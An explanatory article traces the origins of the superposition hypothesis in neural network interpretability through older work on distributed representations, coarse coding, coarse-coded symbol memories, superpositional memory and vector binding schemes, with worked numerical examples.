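# Origins of the Superposition Hypothesis in Research on Distributed Representations

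## Local codes, distributed codes and the superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis is a claim about how artificial neural networks store what they have learned. A network computes with units, each of which holds one number at a time. According to the hypothesis, a trained network may represent many more properties of its input than it has units, by giving each property its own pattern across shared units and tolerating slight interference between the patterns. If this is right, the obvious way to understand a network, asking what each unit stands for, systematically fails. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, gave the hypothesis its present form between 2020 and 2022, but its ingredients appear in older work in neuroscience, on word meanings, and in connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units.

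### Units, directions and features

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, which many papers call neurons. For a given input, each unit takes a value called its activation, and the list of activations in a layer is the activation vector. With two units, this vector is a point on a plane, and with a thousand units, it is a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

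A network that reads words might have a layer of two units that take the values 0.4 and 2.2 for the word "shirts". Neither value means much alone. But suppose the network represents clothing along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and plurals along the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Clothing and plural are then features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. The numbers in a direction are weights for the units. Multiplying each unit's value by its weight in the clothing direction and adding the results gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, which is how far the activation vector (0.4, 2.2) extends along that direction. The same calculation for the plural direction gives 1. Adding twice the clothing direction to the plural direction gives back (0.4, 2.2). The two directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so a change in one feature does not affect the reading of the other. A unit's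 own axis, such as (1, 0), is also a direction, and a feature that lies along it can be the only one that uses that unit.

There is no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the hypothesis, consider three working definitions and say they are not overly attached to the one they prefer. They call a representation linear when features correspond to directions and the features present in an input add up, as clothing and plural do above. The assumption that real networks represent features this way has critics. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector which, added to a language model's activations at four different lengths, steered the model towards four different tasks, which should not happen if a direction stood for one feature and length for its strength.

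### Sixteen coloured shapes

Most later writers start from the definitions in Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the contrast with a toy problem in which units that are either on or off represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. Let the colours be red, green, blue and black, and the shapes circle, square, triangle and star. The patterns below show three ways of coding the objects. The assignment of bit patterns in the last row is arbitrary.

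| Code | Units | Red circle | Blue square | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 0000 0000 0100 0000 | 1000 0000 0100 0000 |
| Colour units and shape units | 8 | 1000 1000 | 0010 0100 | 1010 1100 |
| Dense binary | 4 | 0101 | 0011 | 0111 |

A local code has one unit per object, so it can represent several objects at once without ambiguity. Two objects turn on two units, and anyone who knows the code can tell which objects they stand for. This works for any number of the objects, because each of the 65,536 possible sets has its own pattern. The drawback is the number of units required. Adding a fifth colour would take four more, one for each shape.

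The eight-unit code has four units for colour and four for shape, and each object activates one of each. Whether the code is local depends partly on what counts as an item. Each colour has its own unit, but each object is represented by two units, and the red unit is active for four objects. Adding a fifth colour now takes only one more unit. But the code can be ambiguous when two objects are present at once. A red circle and a blue square activate the same four units as a red square and a blue circle. In 72 of the 120 possible pairs, the objects differ in both colour and shape, and each of these pairs has the same pattern as another pair. The activity does not record which colour goes with which shape, a limitation known as the binding problem.

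The eight-unit code also limits what later parts of the network can do. Suppose a later unit takes a weighted sum of the eight activations and fires when the sum exceeds some threshold. No choice of weights will make it fire for red circles and blue squares but not for red squares or blue circles. The sums for the first two objects add up to the same total as the sums for the other two, because both totals contain the same four weights, so the first two sums cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. The local code allows this selection easily. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) makes this point about selection with a similar example, in a note that reinterprets Thorpe's codes as differing along two axes instead of one.

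The dense code represents sixteen objects with four on-off units, the fewest possible, since four units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. But it cannot reliably represent two objects at once. If a unit is on whenever it is on in either object's pattern, red circle and blue square together produce 0111, which is already the pattern of a third object, perhaps a green star. One object must have the pattern 0000, so adding it to a scene changes nothing. No other rule for combining patterns would help, because all sixteen patterns already represent single objects and there are 120 pairs to tell apart.

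Hinton and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chimpanzees and onions. If the two concepts are alternative patterns over the same units, it is hard to represent both at once, as a network must do to store the fact that chimpanzees like onions. They propose separate groups of units for separate roles, one for whoever does the liking and another for whatever is liked. They also argue that overlapping patterns are useful because when a network adjusts its connections to learn something about chimpanzees, the change carries over to gorillas if the gorilla pattern is similar. When the items are unrelated, this effect is unwanted, and they call it interference.

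Thorpe also described a code between the eight-unit code and the dense one. In Olah's description, this code represents a colour or shape by a combination of units. For example, units A and B on together mean green, and units D and E on together mean square. Each unit responds to a few different things, so it makes more sense to interpret the combinations than the individual units. This is close to the superposition hypothesis, except that the hypothesis does not require activations to be only on or off.

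### More features than dimensions

In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be mutually orthogonal. A network that represented its features along orthogonal directions could therefore have no more features than units. But if the directions need only be almost orthogonal, the number that fit grows exponentially with *d*. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks use almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network noisily simulating a larger one in which every feature has its own unit.

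The noise is called interference, and it arises because the directions are not quite orthogonal, so a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example small enough to work by hand, in which two units represent three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−0.5, 0.87) and blue gets (−0.5, −0.87), so the three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. They are far from orthogonal, but two dimensions allow no better arrangement.

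Now let the colour be pure green. The activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87), and reading along the three directions gives −0.5 for red, 1 for green and −0.5 for blue. The red and blue readings should be 0. The usual fix is a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It changes the readings to 0, 1 and 0, which match the original colour. A weighted sum alone could not do this. The three directions add up to zero, so the responses of any weighted sum to pure red, pure green and pure blue must also add up to zero, but the responses of a detector that gave 1 for green and 0 for the others would add up to 1.

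With red and green both at full strength, the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right two colours come out at half strength. With all three at full strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), which makes white indistinguishable from black. Dark red, with only a third of full red, has the same activation vector as a salmon colour made of full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the ambiguity disappears if no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients. This restriction excludes salmon and white.

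So the scheme requires sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input. It also requires a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, to filter out the interference. In the triangle, all the interference from a single colour is negative, so the ReLU alone removes it. With more features, some of the interference will be positive, and the network also needs a bias, a constant added before the ReLU. If an absent feature has a value of 0.2 and a present one has a value of 1, a bias of −0.3 turns them into −0.1 and 0.7, and the ReLU turns the −0.1 into zero. The 0.7 is too low, but later weights can scale it back up.

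The effect of sparsity is easiest to see with larger numbers, such as 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. By the Welch bound, at least one pair of features must overlap by about 0.03 or more, on a scale where 0 is orthogonal and 1 is identical. Suppose, generously, that every pair overlaps by only 0.03, with positive and negative overlaps mixed at random. If ten features are active at full strength, the reading for an absent feature will typically be about 0.1, positive or negative, which a small bias can remove. If 5,000 are active, the typical error is around 2, twice the reading a present feature would produce by itself, and no bias can separate present features from absent ones.

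It seems plausible that the features of language models are that rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about people with only modest public presences, including themselves, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million of the word fragments a model processes. Most of the information in a model is irrelevant to most sentences. Thorpe's dense code is the limiting case, and *Toy Models of Superposition* also explains that it makes most sense when items never occur together.

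### Polysemantic neurons

The superposition hypothesis became popular as a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to things with no apparent connection, such as poetry and dice. Researchers often find such neurons in trained networks. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, as the hypothesis proposes, some neurons must help represent more than one feature, which makes them polysemantic.

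Polysemanticity does not imply superposition. The network that read "shirts" had two units and two features, so it had no superposition, yet both units changed with both features because the feature directions did not line up with the units' axes. Anyone inspecting those units one at a time would have called them polysemantic. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several other ways that polysemanticity could arise without superposition. Training may stop at a good but untidy solution in which unrelated features share a neuron by accident. The computation itself may also require neurons that mix features. For example, a natural way for a network to multiply *x* by *y* is to compute the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and subtract, and neurons that do this respond to both inputs although the problem has only two dimensions. A network might also represent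 features nonlinearly, or memorise its data in something like Thorpe's dense code, with no meaningful features to find. The essay does not demonstrate any of these in a real model, and its author thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity people see, but observing polysemantic neurons does not rule out the other explanations.

This difference affects which methods researchers can use to find the features. If the features are merely at an angle to the neurons, a rotation of the space will line them up. But no rotation can line them all up if there are more features than dimensions, so researchers then need methods that search for more directions than the space has dimensions.

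In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata accepts that neurons looked polysemantic in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Cammarata and colleagues originally described the phenomenon, but rejects superposition as the reason. Cammarata instead attributes the appearance to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for inspecting it. Whether neurons look polysemantic also depends on whether one examines the inputs that activate them or what they contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) agree that one neuron may fire on unrelated inputs, but report that it contributes two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

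Superposition requires only more features than dimensions, so it could also occur without neurons, for example in a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word and whose individual coordinates nobody expects to mean anything. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) considers transformers, the networks behind current language models, and expects something like superposition in the running vector that passes from layer to layer, but none in the neurons.

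### Several literatures, one word

Parts of this idea appear in several fields whose researchers did not always read each other's work. Connectionists calculated how many items a set of overlapping codes could hold, and built structures by adding vectors that stood for symbols. Other theorists worried about what happens when two patterns are active in the same units at once, or traced forgetting in networks to overlap between old and new memories. Researchers on word embeddings broke the vector of an ambiguous word into a sum of vectors for its senses, and researchers later tried the same kind of decomposition on the vectors of image and language models. Interpretability researchers started with individual neurons, first in vision networks and then in transformers, and later trained very small networks whose features they knew in advance.

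The shared vocabulary is a poor guide to who learned what from whom. In the older literature, "superposition" usually means holding several patterns or associations at once in the same units or weights, generally by adding them. That can happen with fewer items than dimensions and without sparsity. "Distributed representation" is just as loose, since it can describe both the eight-unit code and the four-unit code. Two groups may also arrive at the same arithmetic independently, because both are working with the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Whether these strands form one line of descent therefore has to be judged from what the later authors cited, what they say they were building on, and whether the older work contains the particular claim about sparse features and almost orthogonal directions or only something similar.

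## Capacity arguments for coarse coding

Thorpe's example has only sixteen objects, few enough to check every code by hand. The parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, the connectionists who wrote the 1986 volumes of that name, wanted a general account of how much a given number of units can represent when several respond to the same thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give one in the same chapter that defines local and distributed representations. They conclude that a network can locate something more precisely with broadly tuned units than with the same number of narrowly tuned ones, and they call this use of broad tuning coarse coding. Their main examples are dots and edges in an image. They call these features, but each is a point in a space of a few continuous quantities, such as position and orientation.

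### Broad tuning and accuracy

A dot lies somewhere in a cube with sides of length 1, and 1,000 units, each either on or off, represent its position. A unit turns on when the dot is inside a particular region, called the unit's receptive field. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by moving the dot a standard distance and counting how many different patterns of activity appear along the way.

The local solution cuts the cube into 1,000 small cells, ten along each edge, and gives each cell its own unit. A dot that travels straight from one face to the opposite one passes through ten cells, so the accuracy is 10. In *k* dimensions, *n* cells give an accuracy equal to the *k*th root of *n*, so doubling the number of units in the cube raises the accuracy by only 26%.

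Now let the fields be overlapping spheres of radius *r* = 0.2, with their centres scattered at random through the cube. The pattern of activity changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a sphere. The dot passes through a sphere if the sphere's centre lies inside a cylinder of radius *r* around the dot's path. The cylinder has length 1 and a cross-section of π*r*², or about 0.126, so it contains about 126 of the 1,000 centres. The dot therefore crosses about 126 fields and both enters and leaves most of them, so the pattern changes more than 200 times. A local code with 200 steps along each edge would need 8 million units.

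In *k* dimensions, the cross-section of the cylinder is proportional to *r*ᵏ⁻¹, so the accuracy is proportional to *n*·*r*ᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the number of units now doubles the accuracy, whatever the number of dimensions. Widening the fields also increases accuracy, and the effect grows with the number of dimensions. Doubling the radius makes the code four times as accurate in the cube, and 32 times as accurate for a short edge in three-dimensional space, because specifying the edge takes six numbers. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so widening the fields doesn't change the accuracy.

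Units with larger fields are individually less precise, but together they encode position more precisely. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton explains that two positions have different codes only if at least one field boundary separates them, and a large sphere has more surface than a small one. His earlier derivation, in *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* (1981), starts with two dots a short distance apart. A unit distinguishes them if its field contains only one of them, which happens when the field's centre lies in one of two thin crescents. The volume of these crescents is again proportional to *r*ᵏ⁻¹. For two dots 0.01 apart in the cube, the crescents contain an average of 2.5 of the 1,000 centres, and the dots have different codes about 92% of the time. The ten-by-ten-by-ten cells distinguish dots 0.01 apart along an edge of the cube only 10%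 of the time.

Hinton needed this result because vision seemed to require an impossible number of units. Describing the position, orientation and size of part of an object takes seven numbers, and 100 distinguishable values of each give 10¹⁴ combinations. Hinton pointed out that coarse coding can allow many more discriminable features than units.

Although this resembles the superposition hypothesis, the 10¹⁴ features are combinations of just seven numbers, and the code relies on similar combinations having similar patterns. A dot in the middle of the cube lies in about 34 fields, and a second dot 0.01 away lies in nearly all the same ones, so their activation vectors point in almost the same direction, whereas the superposition hypothesis requires almost orthogonal vectors.

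### Crowding

Accuracy, as defined above, concerns one point at a time. Resolution is how close two points can be and still be distinguishable when both are present, and large fields make it worse. The problem is easiest to see with square fields, which Sullins (1985) uses to analyse the same idea in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*. A local code for a grid of 30 by 30 positions needs 900 units. A coarse code can instead use three overlapping grids of larger squares, where each square covers three by three positions and each grid is shifted one step diagonally from the last. Each grid has about 100 squares, so about 300 units are enough, and the three squares that contain a position identify it uniquely.

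The position (4, 4), for example, lies in three units' squares, which run from 3 to 5, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 6 on both axes. If there is one dot at (3, 3) and another at (5, 5), the first dot turns on the first two of these units, and the second dot turns on the first and third. All three units for (4, 4) are then on, although there is no dot there.

Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that coarse coding works only when the points are sparse. Their rule of thumb is that the fields should be about as wide as the spacing between points that are present together. In the cube, fields 0.4 across leave room for roughly fifteen evenly spaced dots. The local code has no such limit, as with Thorpe's objects. Hinton and colleagues explain the tradeoff by noting that an on-off unit carries the most information when it is on half the time. If only a few items are ever present, the units of a local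 code are almost always off, and coarse coding makes better use of them. But if the items are so dense that a local code already keeps about half its units on, coarse coding can only do harm.

Sullins also tried a different way to save units, combining precise units for each coordinate with a coarse grid that recorded roughly which coordinates belonged together. In the cases tested, this method handled somewhat more points than coarse coding, at most four times as many. Sullins suspected that information loss depended far more on how much one reduced the number of units than on the method.

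Hinton and colleagues describe another limitation, which affects how the rest of the network can use the code. If the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its active units, nearby points will have similar effects because they share most of their units. Coarse coding is therefore useful mainly when the right response to a point is about the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of positions in space, at a fine enough scale, but much less obviously true of words, since *cat* and *cot* look alike and have unrelated meanings.

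### Sets of words in place of regions

The chapter considers this case using a network that maps a word's spelling to its meaning, represented as a set of semantic features. Each unit responds to a set of words rather than a region of space, and it supports every semantic feature that belongs to any word in its set. A feature turns on only if all the active units support it.

The correct semantic features always pass this test. A wrong one passes if, by bad luck, every active unit's set contains some other word with that semantic feature. Suppose each set contains *w* words, each word turns on *u* units, and a semantic feature belongs to a fraction *p* of all meanings. The probability that one unit supports the wrong semantic feature is 1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹, and the probability that all *u* of them do is

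[1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ.

If each unit responds to a set of 50 words and each word turns on ten units, there can be five times as many words as units. The probability that a wrong semantic feature appears is then about 0.008% if the feature belongs to 1% of meanings, but 94% if it belongs to 10%. The units can therefore respond to many unrelated words with little risk of error, as long as the semantic features are rare.

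### A memory for letter triples

*A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes a complete program that uses coarse coding. A production system applies if-then rules to a small set of facts held in working memory. In this system, called DCPS, each fact is a triple of letters, such as (F A B), from an alphabet of 25. There are 15,625 possible triples, and the memory has 2,000 units.

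Each unit has three lists of six letters, chosen more or less at random from an alphabet of 25. It responds to a triple if each letter is in the corresponding list, which is true of 216 triples. The chance that a unit responds to a given triple is therefore (6/25)³, so about 28 of the 2,000 units respond to each one. To store a triple, the program turns on all its units. An observer can then check whether a triple is present by counting how many of its units are on, and Touretzky and Hinton take 75% as enough. When (F A B) and (F C D) are stored, 55 units are on, and no other triple has much more than 40% of its units on.

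As the memory fills up, that gap narrows. Touretzky and Hinton measured how many units were on for the most strongly supported triple that was not in memory. The averages depend heavily on which triples they stored:

| Triples in memory | Highly similar, such as (F A *x*) | Random | No letters in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| 4 | 74% | 48% | 45% |
| 5 | 86% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
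| 20 | | 74% | 66% |
| 25 | | 78% | 70% |

By the 75% criterion, the memory holds about 20 random triples but only four if they all begin with F A. Storing too many similar triples makes it impossible to tell whether (F A P) is present, although (G S Q) is still clearly absent. Deleting a triple also turns off some units that belong to others. Deleting 15 triples very similar to a stored one left none of the stored triple's units on.

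This was acceptable for their purposes because the working memory typically held about half a dozen triples. They calculate that with six facts present, each unit of a local code would carry about 0.005 bits of information, while each unit of DCPS carries about 0.04. This eightfold difference is expected, because DCPS stores the same facts in about an eighth as many units.

The system ran a loop of six rules overnight, through more than 1,000 rule firings, without an error. But its designers had to limit overlap elsewhere. When several coarse-coded groups excite one another, activity tends to spread to more and more units, so the designers used inhibition to let only about 28 units stay on in each group that picks a triple out of memory. They also gave every rule 40 units of its own, because two rules may have almost the same conditions while one adds (H H H) to memory and the other deletes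 it. If such rules shared most of their units, the shared units would have to both excite and inhibit the same fact, and would have no net effect. The limitation that Hinton and colleagues had described applied to these rules because neighbouring items needed opposite responses.

### Ghosts

Touretzky and Hinton measured the capacity of their memory. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, worked out how such memories scale. In their analysis, symbols have no internal structure, and each is represented by an arbitrary set of units. Storing a symbol turns on its units, and a symbol counts as present when all its units are on. As more symbols are stored, they eventually turn on all the units of a symbol that was never stored, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky call a ghost.

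The chance of a ghost is easy to estimate. Let there be *N* units, and let each symbol have *L* of them, chosen at random. One stored symbol leaves a given unit off with probability 1 − *L*/*N*, so after *k* symbols the unit is still off with probability (1 − *L*/*N*)ᵏ. If the units are treated as independent, the probability that all *L* units of some other symbol are on is

[1 − (1 − *L*/*N*)ᵏ]ᴸ.

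Multiplying by the number of symbols not in memory gives the expected number of ghosts.

Suppose a memory has 1,000 units, 50 units per symbol and 10,000 possible symbols. After 20 symbols are stored, a unit is off with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and on with probability 0.64. The chance that 50 particular units are all on is 0.64⁵⁰, about 2 in 10 billion, so the expected number of ghosts among the other 9,980 symbols is about 2 in a million. After 40 symbols, a unit is on with probability 0.87, and the chance of a ghost rises to about 1 in 1,000 for each symbol, or about ten ghosts in total. The units are not quite independent, and the exact figures are slightly lower, but doubling the number of stored symbols still takes this memory from almost perfect to unreliable.

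This scheme is much closer to the superposition hypothesis than the dots in the cube were. It has ten times as many symbols as units, and the symbols' directions are almost orthogonal, since two random patterns of 50 units share 2.5 units on average, an overlap of 5%. The scheme works because few symbols are present at once. One difference is that a unit belonging to two stored symbols is simply on, whereas other connectionists added random vectors together, so contributions from different items could accumulate or cancel.

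Rosenfeld and Touretzky also asked how many units a symbol should have. If it has too few, other symbols easily cover its pattern, and if it has too many, its pattern easily covers others. They found an exact answer for a version of the problem in which each unit belongs to each symbol's pattern with probability *s*. When *k* symbols are stored, a unit prevents a particular ghost if it belongs to that symbol and is still off, which has probability *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ. This probability is largest when *s* = 1/(*k* + 1), and for large *k* it is then about 1/(*ek*), where *e* is about 2.718. The chance that none of the *N* units prevents the ghost is therefore about *e*^(−0.37*N*/*k*). For a fixed risk of error, the number of possible symbols thus grows exponentially with *N*/*k*, the number of units per stored symbol. If the number of possible symbols is also fixed, the number that can be present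 at once grows in proportion to the number of units.

They compared four ways of choosing the patterns. The last column below applies their formulas to 1,000 units and 20 stored symbols.

| How symbols get their units | Risk of any ghost | Growth in possible symbols | Possible symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized patterns with strictly limited overlap | none | at most *e*^(0.37*N*/*k*) | at most 93 million |
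| Random patterns of equal size | 1% | 0.0086 × *e*^(0.47*N*/*k*) | 125 million |
| Each unit assigned independently | 1% | 0.01 × *e*^(0.37*N*/*k*) | 1 million |
| Separate slots with binary codes | none | *e*^(0.35*N*/*k*) | 34 million |

The slots in the last row show that overlap is not the only way to get an exponential number of symbols. The memory is divided into 20 separate slots of 50 units each. A slot holds one symbol as a 25-digit binary number in half of its units and the opposite digits in the other half, so no symbol's active units are a subset of another's. This scheme can handle tens of millions of symbols and never produces a ghost. However, a symbol has no fixed pattern, because it can be stored in any slot. Finding out whether it is present requires checking all 20 slots, whereas an overlapping code requires checking only the same 50 units every time.

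Rosenfeld and Touretzky tested the theory on DCPS. In 10,000 trials, they stored random triples until a ghost appeared, and found that 48 triples could be present before the risk of a ghost reached 1%. This is more than the 20 in Touretzky and Hinton's measurements because a triple now counted as present only if all its units were on. The theory predicted 51 for independently assigned units, so Rosenfeld and Touretzky concluded that the lists of letters reduced capacity very little. They may have underestimated the loss, because DCPS had patterns of nearly equal size, and their own formula for random patterns of equal size gives about 65.

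The calculations assume that any set of symbols is as likely to be stored as any other. Rosenfeld and Touretzky note that if designers knew two symbols would never be in memory together, they could use this to make the memory more efficient. They also say that a local code is better when a large share of the possible symbols must be present at once.

### Designed codes and learned codes

People designed all of these codes. Touretzky and Hinton set the connection strengths in DCPS by hand. When they first drew the lists of letters at random, the number of units per triple ranged from 20 to 36, so they wrote a procedure that swapped letters between units until the numbers were more even. Rosenfeld and Touretzky either drew their patterns at random or searched for good ones by computer. Their calculations prove that a code can have room for far more symbols than it has units, and predict how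 such codes fail when overloaded. The calculations do not involve a network that learns, so we cannot infer from them whether training would produce such a code.

Even a very good code may be too hard to find. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's program took several minutes to find patterns with strictly limited overlap for a memory of 200 units and five stored symbols, and the time grew exponentially as they allowed more overlap. They doubted that a developing brain could find such patterns. Random patterns are much easier to produce and work nearly as well.

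The PDP group sometimes used efficiency arguments to infer what brains do. Researchers had often taken the large receptive fields of many cells in the visual cortex as a step towards recognising a shape wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues suggest that large fields may instead serve to locate features accurately. The idea is reasonable, but large fields are consistent with both explanations, and the capacity argument does not show which is correct.

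Hinton and colleagues saw learning distributed representations as one of the central problems for their theory. Their chapter includes one trained network, which learned to produce the meanings of 20 words from their spellings with 99.9% accuracy. Each unit in its middle layer helped represent many words. Removing one of these units typically made the network slightly worse at several words, whereas removing a unit from a local code would have lost one word completely. Training can therefore produce a distributed code, but this network never had to represent more words than it had units in its middle layer, because there were 20 of each.

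## Sums of symbol vectors in connectionist theory

By the mid-1980s, connectionists who added patterns numerically, rather than just switching units on, were calling this superposition. Some added changes to connection strengths, so that one set of weights stored many memories. Others added activation vectors that represented symbols, which is much closer to the superposition hypothesis. The theory of these symbol vectors includes a calculation of how many can be added before they can no longer be identified from their sum.

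### Many memories in one set of weights

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, wanted to explain how people learn both what dogs look like in general and what one particular dog looks like. Theories that stored every experience separately seemed to require unlimited space. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed a "distributed, superpositional approach to memory", in which each experience slightly changes the connections in a network and the changes add up. They took a phrase for this from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who wrote in 1950 of a kind of algebraic summation.

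Their smallest example has eight units, each connected to the other seven. The first pattern is + − + − + + − −, where the signs stand for inputs of 1 and −1. The network learns by the delta rule, which finds the difference between each unit's external input and its input from the other seven units. The rule then changes each incoming weight in proportion to that difference times the activation of the sending unit. After ten presentations, units with the same sign in the pattern excite each other, units with opposite signs inhibit each other, and the network can restore the whole pattern from part of it.

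The second pattern is + + − − − + − +. It agrees with the first in four places and disagrees in four, so the two are orthogonal. At first the old weights have almost no effect on it, because their contributions nearly cancel. For example, three units push unit 1 up and four push it down. After ten more presentations, the weights are the sum of those that each pattern would have produced alone. Some connections have doubled and others have dropped to zero, but the response to the first pattern has not changed.

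Patterns don't have to be orthogonal for this to work. In a larger simulation, 16 units represented an object's appearance and eight its name. The typical dog and the typical cat looked similar, with a correlation of 0.5, and the typical bagel was unrelated to both. After the network had seen 50 distorted examples of each, the name "cat" produced the correct sign on all 16 visual units, with no apparent contamination from the dog. In another run, the network saw 50 different dogs, each with its own name. It learned the typical dog but no name for it, because the features the dogs shared accumulated in the weights while their differences largely averaged out.

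None of this requires more items than units. The delta rule can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if each unit has a single set of incoming weights that gives it the right input in every pattern. A unit in the larger simulation has 23 incoming weights, so it can generally meet this condition exactly for at most 23 unrelated patterns. The simulation had only three items, the dog, the cat and the bagel.

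### Superposition as a definition

Connectionists applied the word "distributed" to very different codes. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989) that these codes share one essential property, the use of the same resources to represent several contents.

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* discusses the version of the argument that van Gelder published in 1991 and explains why weaker definitions of distributed representation fail to set connectionism apart. Defining a code as distributed if it uses many units for each item would include mental images, since supporters of mental imagery think that an image extends over a whole area of cortex. It would be odd to call such an image distributed in the connectionist sense. A definition based on coarse coding would include Venn diagrams, which also locate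 things by the overlap of broad regions, and traditional theories of reasoning use similar diagrams. Van Gelder therefore required superposition, either of items stored as patterns over the same units or of associations stored in the same weights. Superposition comes in degrees, since two items may share all their units or only some.

This definition covers two different situations. Thorpe's four-unit code uses the same units for all sixteen objects but can represent only one object at a time, whereas McClelland and Rumelhart's weights hold all the stored patterns at once. The dissertation emphasises the second kind, in which a single point in the space of possible representations stands for many contents. The superposition hypothesis usually involves both kinds, because many features use the same units and several may be present in one activation vector.

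The textbook's objection is that traditional symbolic models also use superposition. Many represent a concept as a set of features, and a feature such as having four legs helps represent both dogs and cats. If sharing a feature counts as sharing a resource, superposition does not distinguish connectionist models from symbolic ones.

The philosopher Andy Clark had already answered a similar objection in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993). He agreed that breaking concepts into small features was nothing new, and that traditional programs could also learn such features from statistics. But he argued that connectionist networks differ by creating whole systems of distributed representations and superposing them. The effects show up less in how a network solves its current problem than in how it behaves during learning or when it later learns a new task.

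This seems a good answer for weights. Adding a concept to a list of feature sets doesn't change the other entries, whereas adding a pattern to a network changes weights that also store the old patterns. It is less convincing as a defence of van Gelder's general definition, which also applies to patterns of activity. But the objection counts only against the claim that superposition is unique to connectionism. A definition of distributed representation can be correct even if some symbolic models satisfy it. Van Gelder was later less sure of the whole approach. His encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* allows that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources may be misguided, and that the essence might be some other property.

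### Adding and binding

A sum of vectors is a natural way to represent a set, but, as with Thorpe's colour and shape units, it does not record which items belong together. Several connectionists therefore introduced a second operation, called binding, which combines two vectors into a new one that represents the pair.

Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, published in 1988, binds a role, such as "first letter", to a filler, such as the letter A. The method multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of products is called the tensor product. Suppose A is (1, 2), B is (3, 1), the first position is (0.6, 0.8) and the second is (−0.8, 0.6). The string AB is then the sum of two grids:

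| | A in first position | B in second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.6, 0.8 | −2.4, 1.8 | −1.8, 2.6 |
| Bottom row | 1.2, 1.6 | −0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 2.2 |

The dot product of each row of the sum with the vector for the first position gives the first letter. The top row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is A. The vector for the second position gives (3, 1), which is B. All four units help store both letters, but the answers are exact because the two position vectors are orthogonal.

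Smolensky shows that orthogonal role vectors are convenient but not essential. Fillers can still be extracted as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others, but the pattern that extracts a filler then differs from the role's own vector. This condition limits the number of roles to the number of role units, and the representation saturates gradually as the number of roles approaches that limit. Smolensky also points out that earlier models had used the method without naming it. For instance, Touretzky and Hinton's letter triples amount to a tensor product of three vectors with most of its elements discarded.

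The grids are expensive, though. If roles and fillers have 100 numbers each, a bound pair has 10,000, and using that pair as the filler of another role takes a million. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoids this growth with an operation called circular convolution, which adds up the products in groups. Two vectors of length three have nine products, and the convolution has three numbers, each the sum of three products. The first is

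*t*₀ = *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₁*x*₂,

and the other two follow the same rule with the subscripts shifted. A related operation, circular correlation, approximately undoes the convolution. Correlating *t* with *c* gives back each number in *x*, multiplied by the squared length of *c*, plus a lot of unwanted products. If the numbers in *c* and *x* are random with an average of zero, the unwanted products mostly cancel. The result is a noisy copy of *x*, and a separate "clean-up" memory replaces it with the most similar vector on a list of known items.

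"Mark ate the fish" then becomes a vector for eating, plus the agent role bound to Mark, plus the object role bound to the fish. The vector for the whole sentence has no more numbers than the vector for Mark, so it can fill a role in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Plate calculated that, with vectors of 512 numbers, asking who ate would return Mark rather than one of three other people with a probability of at least 0.996, or 0.984 with 100 other people.

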